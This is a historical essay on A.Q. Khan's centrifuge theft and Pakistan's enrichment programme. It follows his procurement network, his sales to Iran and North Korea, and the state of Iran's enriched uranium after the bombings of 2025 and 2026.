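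Lubbers's account of 1975 fits what happened that October, when Khan lost his access but faced no other consequences. But Lubbers seems to be the only source for the whole story, and Slijper relies on him. Laufer also reports the two requests, but published a month after the interview and dates them to the late 1970s and early 1980s. In the 2006 debate, one MP cited press reports of a different version, in which Lubbers heard nothing from the CIA and took the silence as a reason not to prosecute. Donner said the ministry's files contained no trace of American influence.

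The Americans may well have asked for restraint, but the Dutch may have had no case against Khan in 1975 anyway. Prosecutors needed firm evidence of a crime, and by Donner's account they began to get it only in 1979, when Pakistan's enrichment project became known.

### A conviction that did not last

Prosecutors announced a criminal investigation in February 1981. They issued no arrest warrant because Pakistan would not extradite Khan. On 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, the offence was attempting to obtain secret information about centrifuges. This charge is narrower than the theft of designs that newspapers usually report, and it fits the letters from Pakistan better than anything he did at FDO.

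In 1985 an appeal court overturned the verdict because the summons had gone to an address where Khan was not living. It did not rule on the substance of the case. Prosecutors decided in June 1986 not to try again because the events were ten years old, they could not be sure of delivering a new summons, and convicting Khan again in his absence would have changed nothing. FDO was also charged, apparently for sending parts to Pakistan at Khan's request, but a court acquitted it in November 1984.

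The criminal file has since disappeared. Dawn reported that Anita Leeser, the judge who had sentenced Khan, told Dutch television she suspected the CIA. The state archives inspectorate investigated in 2005 and thought it more likely that clerks had destroyed the file under the normal rules without recording the destruction, although it could not rule out that somebody had borrowed the file and never returned it. When the interior ministry searched again for its Veerman inquiry, it found only the record of the hearing and the judgment, in a provincial archive.

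The Dutch government declared Khan an unwelcome person, but he kept visiting, sometimes in secret and at least three times with official permission on humanitarian grounds. In December 1988 the police caught him in the country and expelled him.

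## 1976–1998: Pakistan builds its enrichment plant

The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) launched a centrifuge project, Project 706, in October 1974, before A.Q. Khan returned to Pakistan. The engineer Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood was in charge. In February 1975 Bhutto approved $350 million for this and several other nuclear schemes. The fullest account is *Eating Grass* (2012), by Feroz Hassan Khan, a former Pakistani nuclear official. For the early years it relies heavily on two men with opposite interests: Mahmood, whom A.Q. Khan replaced in 1976, and Javed Arshad Mirza, who worked for A.Q. Khan and eventually succeeded him.

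### A project in old barracks

Mahmood's staff worked in dilapidated barracks near Islamabad airport, with tin roofs, no air conditioning and, by Mirza's account, lots of snakes. They planned to run a few test machines there, build a pilot plant at Sihala and put the full plant at Kahuta, a site near the capital with mountains on three sides. They also surveyed more than 300 Pakistani businesses that might be able to make parts. Mahmood said his team already had a complete design for a Zippe-type machine. He also claimed to have left a research centre outside Rome with drawings of an Italian plant and its centrifuges, and to have copied them at his hotel.

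Khan was helping from abroad by then. He visited Mahmood at Easter 1975 with documents and some broken centrifuge parts. That summer the two of them and S.A. Butt, the purchasing agent in Belgium, set up a regular supply. They installed a photocopier at the Dutch home of Khan's brother, who worked for the airline KLM, and Butt sent the copies to Islamabad by diplomatic bag. Mirza, who had no reason to support Mahmood's account, also remembered photocopied drawings and notes from Khan. So the Dutch minister who told parliament in 2006 that Khan had probably taken no blueprints was almost certainly wrong, although many seem to have gone by diplomatic bag rather than in Khan's luggage.

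The two witnesses disagree about what the project had achieved by mid-1976. Mahmood claimed that Khan inherited a great deal. Mirza's answer was "Nothing. We were too busy on meetings." The truth is probably in between. *Eating Grass* dates the first spinning test machines to June 1976, a month before Khan took over, but a machine that spins may still be far from enriching uranium.

### Khan gets his own laboratory

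Khan joined in April 1976 as director of research and development under Mahmood, on less pay than his colleagues. He soon began complaining, and part of his dispute with Mahmood and the PAEC's chairman, Munir Ahmad Khan, was about strategy. They wanted Pakistani industry to learn to make the parts, while A.Q. Khan wanted to buy whatever he could abroad and leave the learning for later. He also accused Mahmood of buying substandard steel. Around the same time, somebody accused Mahmood and Munir Khan of belonging to the Ahmadi sect. Pakistan's parliament had declared the sect non-Muslim, and its members could not work on secret programmes. Investigators later cleared Mahmood of both accusations.

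Some PAEC officials say that A.Q. Khan threatened to leave unless he got the whole project. Mirza says Khan only asked Bhutto to release him. According to Agha Shahi, then foreign secretary, Bhutto wanted to dismiss Munir Khan as well, but Shahi persuaded him to keep Munir Khan as chairman, give A.Q. Khan independent charge of the centrifuges and "see if he can produce results". On 17 July 1976 Shahi took both Khans to Mahmood's office and told Mahmood to hand over the keys, the drawings and the records.

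The new organisation was called Engineering Research Laboratories until May 1981, when General Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, renamed it Khan Research Laboratories (KRL). Khan reported directly to the prime minister's office, and the foreign secretary and other senior officials sat on his supervisory board. The army acquired the land at Kahuta and provided engineers to build on it. This was unusual support for a 40-year-old metallurgist who had never run a plant. Without it, Khan would have achieved very little with what he brought from the Netherlands.

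### From one rotor to a plant

The team first struggled to keep a rotor in one piece. Mirza and his colleagues were congratulating each other on an early test when the machine exploded, and a splinter cut through the neck of a glass bottle and stuck in the ceiling. After that, they turned the machine to face the wall. Some later machines did not spin, and others spun without separating anything. A fault in the Dutch design kept causing crashes until Khan corrected it using what he knew of the German G-2. By late 1977 the team had built rotors for its first centrifuge type, the P-1.

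At 2 a.m. on 4 June 1978 a machine at Sihala enriched uranium, and everyone present signed a dated piece of paper. Khan later gave the date as 6 April in a television interview. By February 1979 a test cascade of 54 machines was running. Cascades caused new problems, and at times the entire pilot plant crashed because the team had linked the machines incorrectly.

Khan's dates for the later steps are less reliable. The table compares them with American assessments, most of them from the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016).

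| Step | Khan's date | American assessments at the time |
|---|---|---|
| First enrichment | 1978 | Officials discovered the project in the same year |
| Highly enriched uranium | 1983 | June 1983: no significant quantity yet. 1986: enough for at least one bomb |
| Ability to explode a device | End of 1984 | 1985: probably a workable design, but a year or two short of being able to make enough uranium |

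Khan also said that an earthquake in September 1981 had wrecked the centrifuges at Kahuta, about 4,000 of them according to *Eating Grass*, and that he had installed 5,000 more within two years. These numbers look much too high. David Albright's *Pakistan's Inventory of Weapon-Grade Uranium and Weapon-Grade Plutonium Dedicated to Nuclear Weapons* (2015) cites a European expert who had followed the programme for years. He said that Pakistan had installed almost 1,000 P-1s in the early 1980s, and that about 30% failed within three months and nearly all within six. Albright assumes that the number of centrifuges reached only 3,000 by 1985. The earthquake was real, and at least two more destroyed hundreds of machines before engineers learned to build shock-resistant foundations. But ordinary breakdowns evidently did a lot of damage too, and Khan may have blamed the earthquake because it was less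 embarrassing to report to a military dictator.

Khan and his colleagues concluded that the P-1 would never be reliable. From 1985 to about 1991 they replaced it, cascade by cascade, with the P-2. The P-2 was harder to build but produced about 5 SWU a year, compared with the 1.5 that Albright assumes for the P-1.

The difference mattered because Pakistan's cascades were wasteful. Khan's documents for customers imply 300 to 380 SWU per kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, against 202 in Holdren's idealised calculation. At that rate, 3,000 P-1s running without breakdowns would make 12 to 15 kilograms a year, slightly less than one Pakistani warhead needs. The American estimate for 1987, when some P-2s were probably running, was one bomb a year.

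Pakistan reportedly stopped making weapons-grade uranium in 1991, although it kept enriching uranium to lower levels. On Albright's assumptions, it had about 8,000 P-2 centrifuges by 1998.

### What other people contributed

Khan had help working out the physics of the centrifuge. Ghulam Dastagir Alam, a theoretical physicist with a London doctorate, was head of design, though he had probably never seen a centrifuge when the project began. *Eating Grass* names him, Fakhar Hashmi and Anwar Ali as the three outstanding contributors to the first enrichment. All three had come from the PAEC, and Munir Khan had some justification for calling the team that achieved the enrichment "the best brains of PAEC".

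By then the PAEC and KRL barely spoke to each other. Munir Khan thought centrifuges were a waste of money and stopped sending KRL new staff. The PAEC had to supply the uranium hexafluoride, but its chemists did not know how pure KRL needed the gas to be, and neither side would ask the other. A.Q. Khan refused the first consignment, but an official inquiry found nothing wrong with the gas. The rivalry wasted a good deal of time, but Zia encouraged it because it kept both sides working hard and gave him two sources of information.

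KRL could continue without the PAEC's gas because China had already sent 15 tons. Chinese help is the least documented part of the story. Nobody Feroz Hassan Khan interviewed would discuss it, so he relied on Western sources, some personal knowledge and conjecture. By his account, Zia sent a general to China after the 1981 earthquake and obtained about 50 kilograms of HEU and a crude bomb design, supposedly a copy of one that China had tested in 1966. He describes the uranium as a loan. Albright also writes that China supplied 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in the early 1980s, and that Pakistan's first weapons used Chinese uranium and design data. The Congressional Research Service says only that China "may" have provided design information.

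If the 50 kilograms did arrive, they were a very large contribution, since Albright estimates that Pakistan made only about 125 kilograms of its own by the end of 1991. Khan claimed a working device in 1984, but a year later American analysts thought that Kahuta could not yet make enough uranium for one. The Chinese uranium would explain how both could have been right.

Pakistan reportedly let China study and copy the Western technology that Pakistan had bought. Access to Khan's European purchases may therefore have been part of what China received in return for its help.

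Pakistan also had its own bomb designers, at the PAEC. Their work began in late 1972, well before Khan wrote to Bhutto, when two theoretical physicists came home from a research centre in Italy to do the calculations. Their budget for foreign literature was $1,000, so they paid for some of it themselves. They finished a first theoretical design in 1978. In the early 1980s Zia told KRL to design a bomb as well, but after about six years he gave the job back to the PAEC, partly because he thought Khan too indiscreet.

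The PAEC also carried out Pakistan's tests in May 1998, after India had tested. Its scientist Samar Mubarakmand promised the government he could be ready in ten days, which KRL probably could not have matched. According to *The Battle of the Khans* (Krepon 2012), Khan wrote to the prime minister dismissing the PAEC's team as "carpenters and blacksmiths", then asked to push the button himself. The team refused and gave the honour to a junior colleague who had worked on the trigger. Pakistan announced six tests, on 28 and 30 May, and seismic readings suggested yields of roughly ten and five kilotons respectively. Albright estimates that the tests used 90 to 120 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Khan's work on enriching uranium was still essential, because Pakistan's first reactor for making plutonium, the other bomb material, had started up only that April.

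### Buying the plant

Carnegie Endowment (2006) calls Khan "a brilliant shopper, trade expediter and salesman, not a great technologist". This slightly understates his technical ability, since he corrected the Dutch design, but his commercial skill is hard to dispute. He spoke several languages and had lived in Europe for 15 years. His old professor, Martin Brabers, said that he was so charming that he could buy things other Pakistanis could not. Khan called it "rubbish" that he had stolen lists of suppliers, and said that he knew the firms and their addresses from his job. That may be partly true. If so, his knowledge would have been harder to guard than a written list, because searching a departing employee cannot reveal what he remembers.

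Khan did not start the buying, which Butt had been doing for the PAEC since 1975, but the purchases became larger and more specialised after he took over. Some of the main ones were:

- A Dutch firm agreed to supply 6,500 hardened steel tubes and delivered them between November 1976 and September 1979. The government tried to stop the sale but had no law to stop it with. Khan's friend Henk Slebos acted as middleman.
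- The Swiss company CORA built a unit to feed uranium gas into the centrifuges and collect it afterwards. It was so large that Pakistan chartered three transport aircraft to carry it home in 1978. The unit was not on the list of controlled nuclear goods.
- Leybold-Heraeus, a West German vacuum company, sold equipment for handling the gas. Its executives discussed several designs with Alam, accepted his changes and told him, "We know exactly what you want." One employee, Gotthard Lerch, later joined Khan's network.
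- The British firm Emerson supplied inverters for the centrifuge motors between December 1977 and August 1978.

Pakistan was buying advice as well as hardware. A supplier who discusses a design with a customer, or adapts a product to fit the design, passes on some of his experience. But the customers had to know enough to ask the right questions. When KRL's engineers found faults in the first inverters, they sent back a list of complicated changes for the next batch. This surprised Emerson's staff, who had not expected Pakistanis to notice the faults.

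The suppliers needed little persuading. Khan said that European firms "literally begged us to buy". Pakistan was willing to pay double the usual price, and the German magazine *Stern* counted about 70 German firms that did nuclear-related business with Pakistani buyers in the 1980s. When one country banned an export, Khan's buyers ordered from another country or routed the goods through Dubai or Singapore. When governments banned complete machines, his buyers switched to components, and later to the materials for making them.

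### Why the buying left a trail

Pakistan's orders for centrifuge parts were harder to hide than the copying of drawings, which Khan's brother could do at home without anybody noticing. Pakistan needed parts for several thousand centrifuges that kept breaking, so the orders were large and repeated, and each passed through a firm's sales office, a shipper and usually a customs post. Pakistan could explain a few inverters by its textile industry, which uses them, but not a long series of orders with very particular specifications.

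Ernst Piffl, the German dealer who had arranged the Emerson order, lost the follow-up contract to a company owned by Khan's friends Peter Griffin and Abdus Salam. Piffl then told Frank Allaun, a British Labour MP, about the inverters, and Allaun raised the matter in Parliament. Piffl may have acted out of pique, or Emerson may have worked out from KRL's list of changes what the inverters were for.

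According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence found the centrifuge project only in 1978, later than it should have. In 1979, the *Washington Post* named Khan as the engineer who had left Almelo with "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints" (Mian, 2007, *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*). Kahuta was still a building site then.

### Why nobody stopped it

Britain put inverters on its export control list, but officials had modest hopes for the ban. According to a Foreign Office paper described in NonPro Archive's *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023), Pakistan already had the technology to make its own inverters, and delay might be the best available result. A British note summarised in NonPro Archive's *Page 86 from FCO 372113* (2023) was more optimistic, because learning to make inverters would take Pakistan much longer than buying them. The note also raised the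 concern that a foreign competitor would take the order, harming both non-proliferation and the British manufacturer.

So London and Washington asked other governments to join in. In November 1978 they sent formal protests to the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of countries that export nuclear technology, and Washington sent about 300 more over the next three years. Williamson's review for the American arms control agency, *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan* (1981), credited the protests with stopping shipments from France, West Germany, Norway and Switzerland. Khan complained to his friend Abdul Aziz Khan in Canada that everything was being held up and that "we will have to do some work ourselves".

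This policy was weak because KRL could make parts itself. Its engineers took apart imported inverters and learned to copy them, while Abdul Aziz Khan helped arrange 11 shipments of inverter components through Dubai before Canadian officials stopped the twelfth. A French firm delivered only part of an order for 10,000 small metal parts before its government intervened, but by then Pakistan had learned enough to make the rest. Export controls would probably have hurt the project far more if governments had imposed them in 1976, when KRL had few samples to copy and little skill at copying them.

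European governments were also reluctant. In November 1979 the American ambassador Gerard Smith toured four allied capitals to ask for a tougher line and found "little enthusiasm", according to documents quoted by DNA India. West Germany received nearly a hundred American protests and did little about most of them. It had a large nuclear industry to protect, and many people in that industry suspected that the restrictions would benefit American companies.

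The United States considered harsher measures. National Security Archive's *New Documents Cite A. Q. Khan's Lead Role in Pakistani "Shopping Expeditions" for Nuclear Supplies* (2021) reports that officials discussed the "brutal" possibility that "some other country" might destroy the plants. But in December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. CIA analysts reported that Pakistani officials now thought the Americans had "reconciled" themselves to a Pakistani bomb.

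Washington still raised some objections. In July 1982 President Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia in secret with what Walters called "incontrovertible intelligence", according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Part of Washington's worry was that publicity would endanger American aid to Pakistan. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) includes an official's suspicion that the State Department had influenced the trial of a Pakistani nuclear smuggler to avoid upsetting relations. The United States cut off aid in 1990, after Pakistan had its bomb and Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

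Western governments had plenty of information about Pakistan's enrichment work from 1978 onwards. Until 1979 they mostly lacked the laws to act on it, and after that the United States had other priorities.

### How good were the stolen designs?

In his 2022 revisionist history, *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb*, Mansoor Ahmed calls the designs incomplete and inaccurate. By some accounts, Alam reached the same conclusion when he reviewed them in 1976. The fault in the Dutch machine supports this view, as does Khan's 1977 letter to Frits Veerman, where he wrote that without the items he was asking for, "the research would come to a standstill". Mirza thought it impossible to build a running centrifuge from the drawings alone, and said the team had to teach itself to operate a plant.

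The G-2 design helped Khan to correct the Dutch one, and a version of it became the mainstay of the programme. The URENCO cascade designs also allowed KRL to replace P-1s with P-2s without rebuilding the pipework. Khan's claim in 1990 that the cascades were part of "a hundred percent Pakistani effort" is hard to reconcile with this reliance on foreign designs. Albright knows how badly the early machines performed, but still describes the stolen technology as an "enormous boost".

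Pakistan may also have kept stealing. A later design, the P-4, reportedly resembles a URENCO machine that dates from 1979 at the earliest. Arms Control Wonk's *When Did Pakistan Stop Theiving?* quotes the trade reporter Mark Hibbs, who thought a confirmed link would point to a source inside URENCO's programme after Khan. If so, what Khan took in 1975 was a good start but needed updating.

A better criticism of the designs is that they were too difficult to build. Kemp estimates that Pakistan needed six years to get a working machine, while countries that developed simpler ones on their own took two years on average. (He must be counting to something later than the first enrichment, which came less than four years after Project 706 began, perhaps to a machine reliable enough for a plant.) URENCO's designers wanted more output from each centrifuge and had good workshops, which Khan's staff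 lacked. If Kemp is right, Pakistan might have had a basic centrifuge sooner if it had stuck with Mahmood's Zippe-type machine instead of using URENCO's designs.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Khan. Some of the countries that developed centrifuges independently, such as Sweden and Italy, had far more industry than Pakistan. A working centrifuge is also only the first step in building a plant, and a simple one produces less. The copy Zippe built in Virginia produced 0.45 SWU a year, so Pakistan would have needed about 10,000 of them, with the extra pipes and power supplies, to match 3,000 P-1s.

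### Pakistan without Khan

Khan's supporters believe he saved Pakistan many years. He boasted that he had done in seven years what took the West twenty. Shahi and Mirza thought the project was making no progress until he came, and Mirza remembered him making everyone work "seven days a week, from morning till midnight".

This kind of drive may have mattered more than the drawings. In MIT's *Scott Kemp on rethinking nuclear security efforts*, Kemp, whose research makes him sceptical about the importance of stolen designs, says the hard part is still knowing how to run a research programme. Mahmood apparently did not know how to do this, but Khan did, although people usually remember him as a thief.

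In 1964, Union Carbide forecast that such a project would take a country like Pakistan about nine years with plenty of outside help. Pakistan got European know-how, European equipment and some Chinese help. Counting from October 1974, its project took nine years by Khan's dates and about twelve by the American ones. That is close for a guess made a decade earlier, and it suggests that Khan's project went about as fast as one would expect with that much help.

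Without Khan, Pakistan would still have had a motive, since India had defeated it in war in 1971 and had tested a bomb. It would also have had Bhutto's funding, the PAEC's physicists and China's friendship. But the enrichment project probably got money so quickly because of Khan's letters and his meeting with Bhutto in December 1974, and his contacts explain much of what it could buy. Progress on the alternative, plutonium, was slow. The United States put pressure on France over the reprocessing plant France had agreed to sell, and Pakistan did not have its own production reactor until 1998. The PAEC might have built one sooner if KRL had not been competing with it for money and staff.

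Pakistan would most likely have built a bomb anyway, but some years later, perhaps in the early 1990s. By then the Soviet army would have left Afghanistan, and Washington would have had much less reason to overlook the nuclear program.

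## From 1987: sales to Iran and North Korea, and what came of them

By the late 1980s KRL was switching to the P-2 centrifuge, which left Khan with P-1s and parts that Pakistan no longer wanted. He also had drawings, which he could sell as often as he liked, and suppliers, middlemen and shippers with ten years' experience moving centrifuge equipment across borders.

Laufer reports that in the mid-1980s Khan began to order twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and treats this as the start of an export business. According to *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (Pollack 2012), an article for *Playboy*, Pakistani investigators later suspected Khan of buying more than he needed and keeping a share of the payments. That could also explain the extra orders, and the surplus parts may well have led him to look for a buyer. Western intelligence services apparently missed the change. They had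 watched Khan's purchases since the late 1970s and assumed that everything was for Pakistan.

The network needed little change to start exporting. In Dubai, S. Mohammad Farooq and his nephew B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, already handled equipment on its way to KRL, and they could send goods the other way as easily. Some of the European suppliers also found customers. Khan's first known sales pitch, to Libya in 1984, failed, but in 1985 employees of Leybold-Heraeus, the German firm that had sold him gas-handling equipment, apparently put him in touch with Iran. From 1987 KRL's scientists also published technical papers containing information that Western governments classified. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) suggests that these papers may also have served as advertising.

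One explanation of Khan's motives is money and pan-Islamic resentment of Western controls. Pollack thinks he mostly wanted admiration and needed money to buy it. According to a Pakistani intelligence summary, part of Iran's first payment did go to Khan's welfare and education projects.

### What Iran bought

Iran turned to the black market after nearly all its other attempts to buy nuclear technology failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, described these attempts in a report to its board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007). After the 1979 revolution, Western companies left nuclear contracts worth about $10 billion unfulfilled. In the 1980s Iran tried and failed to buy research reactors from Argentina, China, India and the Soviet Union. On 28 February 1987 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote to the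 prime minister about acquiring centrifuge technology, adding that the work "should be treated fully confidentially". The prime minister endorsed the plan five days later.

The only surviving record of the network's offer is one handwritten page, which Iran showed to inspectors in January 2005. According to an IAEA official's description of the page, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *1987 Meeting Between Iran and AQ Khan Network* (2005), the seller offered a dismantled sample centrifuge, with the drawings and specifications for producing more. He also offered equipment for turning uranium gas back into metal and casting it, a step towards making a bomb. Iran says it did not take up this part of the offer. It received a 15-page document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, which it says it never requested.

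Estimates of what reached Iran, and when, come from people with different reasons to shade the truth.

| When | What moved | Price | Whose evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | P-1 drawings and specifications, and some parts of two dismantled machines | $1 million, according to Khan; "a few million", according to Pollack | Iran; the IAEA found its account consistent with other information |
| 1989–1991 | P-1 parts and sub-assemblies | Unknown | Pakistan's government, reported by Laufer |
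| 1994–1996 | Two containers of P-1s, and more documents | About $3 million | Tahir, to the Malaysian police; Iran and the IAEA confirm P-1 deliveries in these years |
| 1996 | A full set of general P-2 drawings | Nothing | Iran and members of the network |
| 1994–1999 | Technical advice at 13 meetings | Probably part of the second deal | Iran |

The network almost certainly supplied Iran after 1991, although Pakistan's government denies it. The IAEA interviewed Libyan officials and members of the network and concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods that Iran received from 1994. UN sanctions had made delivery to Libya difficult, so the network evidently sold the goods to Iran instead. Iran says that the network made the first approach in 1993, but the IAEA could not confirm this, and members of the network gave a different account.

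Laufer says the $3 million paid for P-2 parts. That looks like a mistake, since Albright and Hinderstein, citing the Malaysian police report, say it paid for two containers of P-1s, and the IAEA found no credible evidence that Iran acquired any P-2 parts in those years. Laufer also mentions a suspected deal in 1987 for 50,000 P-1s, which is hard to believe because, by Iran's own account, its programme then employed three researchers.

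Training is the least certain item. Pakistan and Iran reportedly signed a secret cooperation agreement in 1986 or 1987, under which at least six Iranians would study at Pakistani nuclear institutes. Laufer thinks some may also have trained at KRL, though any such training does not seem to have helped much.

Iran's P-1 parts were of such bad quality that it got the P-2 drawings as compensation, at a meeting in Dubai in 1996. Kemp told Pollack that Khan was "consciously selling junk", including rejected drawings and broken components. In a statement to the Pakistani authorities in 2004, Khan wrote that he had never seriously believed the Iranians or the Libyans could master the technology. He was trying to play down his offence, but the quality of what he sent suggests he may have meant it.

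Secondhand equipment, unlike drawings, could also carry traces of uranium from earlier use. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on Iranian centrifuge equipment, although Iran said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2%. Iran blamed contamination from imported parts, according to a 2005 IAEA report republished by the Acronym Institute, and in October 2003 it admitted that the parts had come from Pakistan.

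### Twenty years to 3,000 machines

Iran had a clear advantage that Pakistan had lacked in 1976, because it was buying the stolen design along with at least some of Pakistan's corrections to it. Many of the papers Iran received dated from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s, according to the IAEA (2005), and KRL was learning to build the P-1 in those years. The inspectors who first saw Iran's centrifuges in 2003 recognised a modified Dutch design.

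Even so, Iran made very slow progress. From 1987 to 1993 its three researchers studied how centrifuges behave, assembled them and tried to have parts made in Iran. They had no help from universities and, Iran says, did not ask the network to solve their technical problems. In the 1990s Iran still struggled to make parts and reliable machines, and it assigned few people to the project until 1997. It successfully tested P-1 centrifuges only at the end of the decade. Then it chose Natanz as the site for a plant and had the parts made in Iranian workshops, most of them owned by military companies.

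By 3 November 2007 Iran had installed 2,952 centrifuges at Natanz, in 18 cascades of 164, and had fed uranium gas into all of them. They were taking in less gas than a plant of that design should. Iran reported enrichment of 4.8%, but the highest level inspectors had measured was 4.0%.

Pakistan enriched its first uranium less than four years after starting its centrifuge project. Iran needed more than ten years to test a P-1 centrifuge successfully and twenty to fill a hall with them. Albright and Hinderstein write that Khan's help let Iran skip many difficult research steps. That can be true only if Iran made little effort in the first ten years, as the staffing suggests. Part of the later delay was political, because Iran suspended enrichment for much of the period from late 2003 to early 2006 while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany.

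### Bare hands

The best-known story about Iran's difficulties comes from Gholam-Reza Aqazadeh, the head of its atomic energy organisation, who said in a television interview on 12 April 2006 that centrifuges had "turned to powder". In Carrigan's retelling, a significant number of machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves, and at first the engineers did not know why.

They eventually found the cause. The technicians were assembling the centrifuges with their bare hands, which left traces of sweat and skin on the parts. A centrifuge rotor spins so fast that a tiny extra weight on one side can throw it off balance and wreck it. They solved the problem by having the technicians wear fabric gloves.

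The assemblers at Kahuta presumably knew this, but the Iranians dealt largely with Khan's middlemen, traders who had probably never assembled a centrifuge. Even a skilled assembler might not have thought to mention the gloves, because people stop noticing them once they wear them every day.

The story has become a standard example of what drawings leave out. It is a good example, but people tend to make too much of it. It rests on one interview with an official who had strong reason to show Iranian engineers solving their own problems. Carrigan estimates that Iran lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work. Even a dozen such problems would account for only a small part of the twenty years.

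### From the P-2 drawings to the missing uranium

Iran did nothing with its P-2 drawings for six years. Its officials told the IAEA that they did not yet have the technical and scientific ability to make the machine. In 2002 they hired a private company to build a modified version. The company's owner found almost everything he needed in Iran, but had to get some parts, including magnets, from abroad. He bought 150 magnets and then tried to order tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled. The contract ended in March 2003. KRL's buyers had run into the same problem in the 1970s.

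Iran kept using and developing Khan's centrifuge designs after these events. In November 2007 it told the IAEA that it was testing a new generation of centrifuge but had not yet used uranium gas in the tests. Iran's IR-1 is its version of the P-1, and its IR-2m is descended from the P-2. Iran later added more productive machines, such as the IR-6, but in 2025, half a century after Khan left FDO, it was still running IR-1s alongside them.

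On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. According to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026), Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Little further enrichment would be needed, because uranium at 60% has already received about 97% of the work required to reach 93%, according to the SWU formula with Holdren's assumptions. The IAEA nevertheless said that it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

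The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and attacked several nuclear sites for a second time (Ramakrishnan, *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny*, 2026). In June, American officials described a draft agreement under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium (Associated Press, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). But in October the American vice president still demanded a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war. In November, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran still refused to send the uranium abroad.

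Nobody outside Iran can say where all of that uranium is. In March 2026 the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said he believed a significant amount was in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant there on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material. By 19 November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025. According to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026), they had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the previous quarter.

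Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium is therefore far smaller than it was in early 2025. Its ability to rebuild is harder to judge. In 1994 it depended on Khan's shipments for its centrifuges, but it has since built thousands of its own, and bombing a plant does not erase its builders' knowledge.

### North Korea's missiles and Khan's centrifuges

There is much less evidence on North Korea, and most of it comes from Khan, Pakistani officials and what North Korea has chosen to show. IAEA inspectors have not been in the country since 2009, and its government denied for years that it had a centrifuge programme.

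North Korea began to study centrifuges around 1987. According to Pollack, Khan told a Pakistani general that he had supplied the North Koreans in the 1980s but that they could not use what they had bought. The more serious trade grew out of missile cooperation between Pakistan and North Korea, which began in 1992. KRL based its Ghauri missile on North Korea's No Dong. Khan started to travel there in the mid-1990s and made at least 13 visits, according to Laufer. Military staff from KRL went with him, and they could have taken centrifuge equipment along because programmes under the defence ministry were exempt from the usual export controls.

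Whether Pakistan paid for the missiles with centrifuges is disputed. There are at least three versions:

- Khan later admitted sending centrifuges and other equipment as part payment for missiles. A shortage of foreign currency in 1996 would have made barter attractive to Pakistan.
- In a letter to his wife in December 2003, he wrote that a top general had accepted a $3 million bribe from North Korea through him and then told him to supply "some drawings and machines".
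- The Pakistani government says that its official cooperation with North Korea covered only conventional weapons.

The first two versions could both be true if the missiles were given in exchange and the bribe was a commission. Khan had an obvious interest in blaming generals, and a former army chief whom he accused of knowing about the exchange denies it. In the summer of 2001, American satellites photographed missile parts being loaded onto a Pakistani cargo plane near Pyongyang, but nobody has produced proof of what Pakistan sent in return.

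Laufer says that from about 1997 Khan may have supplied goods including old and discarded centrifuges, drawings, technical data and some depleted uranium gas. The Pakistani government says the transfers stopped in 2001, but others believe they continued until 2003.

North Korea seems to have chosen the P-2 for its own plant, a sensible choice for a country able to build the more productive machine. In April 2003 German authorities intercepted a ship carrying metal tubes to North Korea, and the tubes' specifications suggested they were for P-2 casings. The shipment also suggests that North Korea was making its own centrifuges by then, or preparing to, since a buyer of finished machines would not need the tubes.

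North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, used plutonium from its own reactor, so it did not depend on centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein reported that year that American officials thought North Korea might be close to finishing an enrichment plant with thousands of centrifuges, while other governments and independent experts doubted it.

The Americans were probably nearer the truth. In November 2010 North Korea showed a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, to American visitors including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. His hosts told him the plant had 2,000 centrifuges, all made in North Korea, and a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. The visitors could not check this, but the figures are plausible because they imply 4 SWU per machine, slightly less than the usual estimate for a P-2, and Pollack writes that the centrifuges resembled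 P-2s. If North Korea used the whole capacity to make weapons-grade uranium, it could produce enough for one or two bombs a year.

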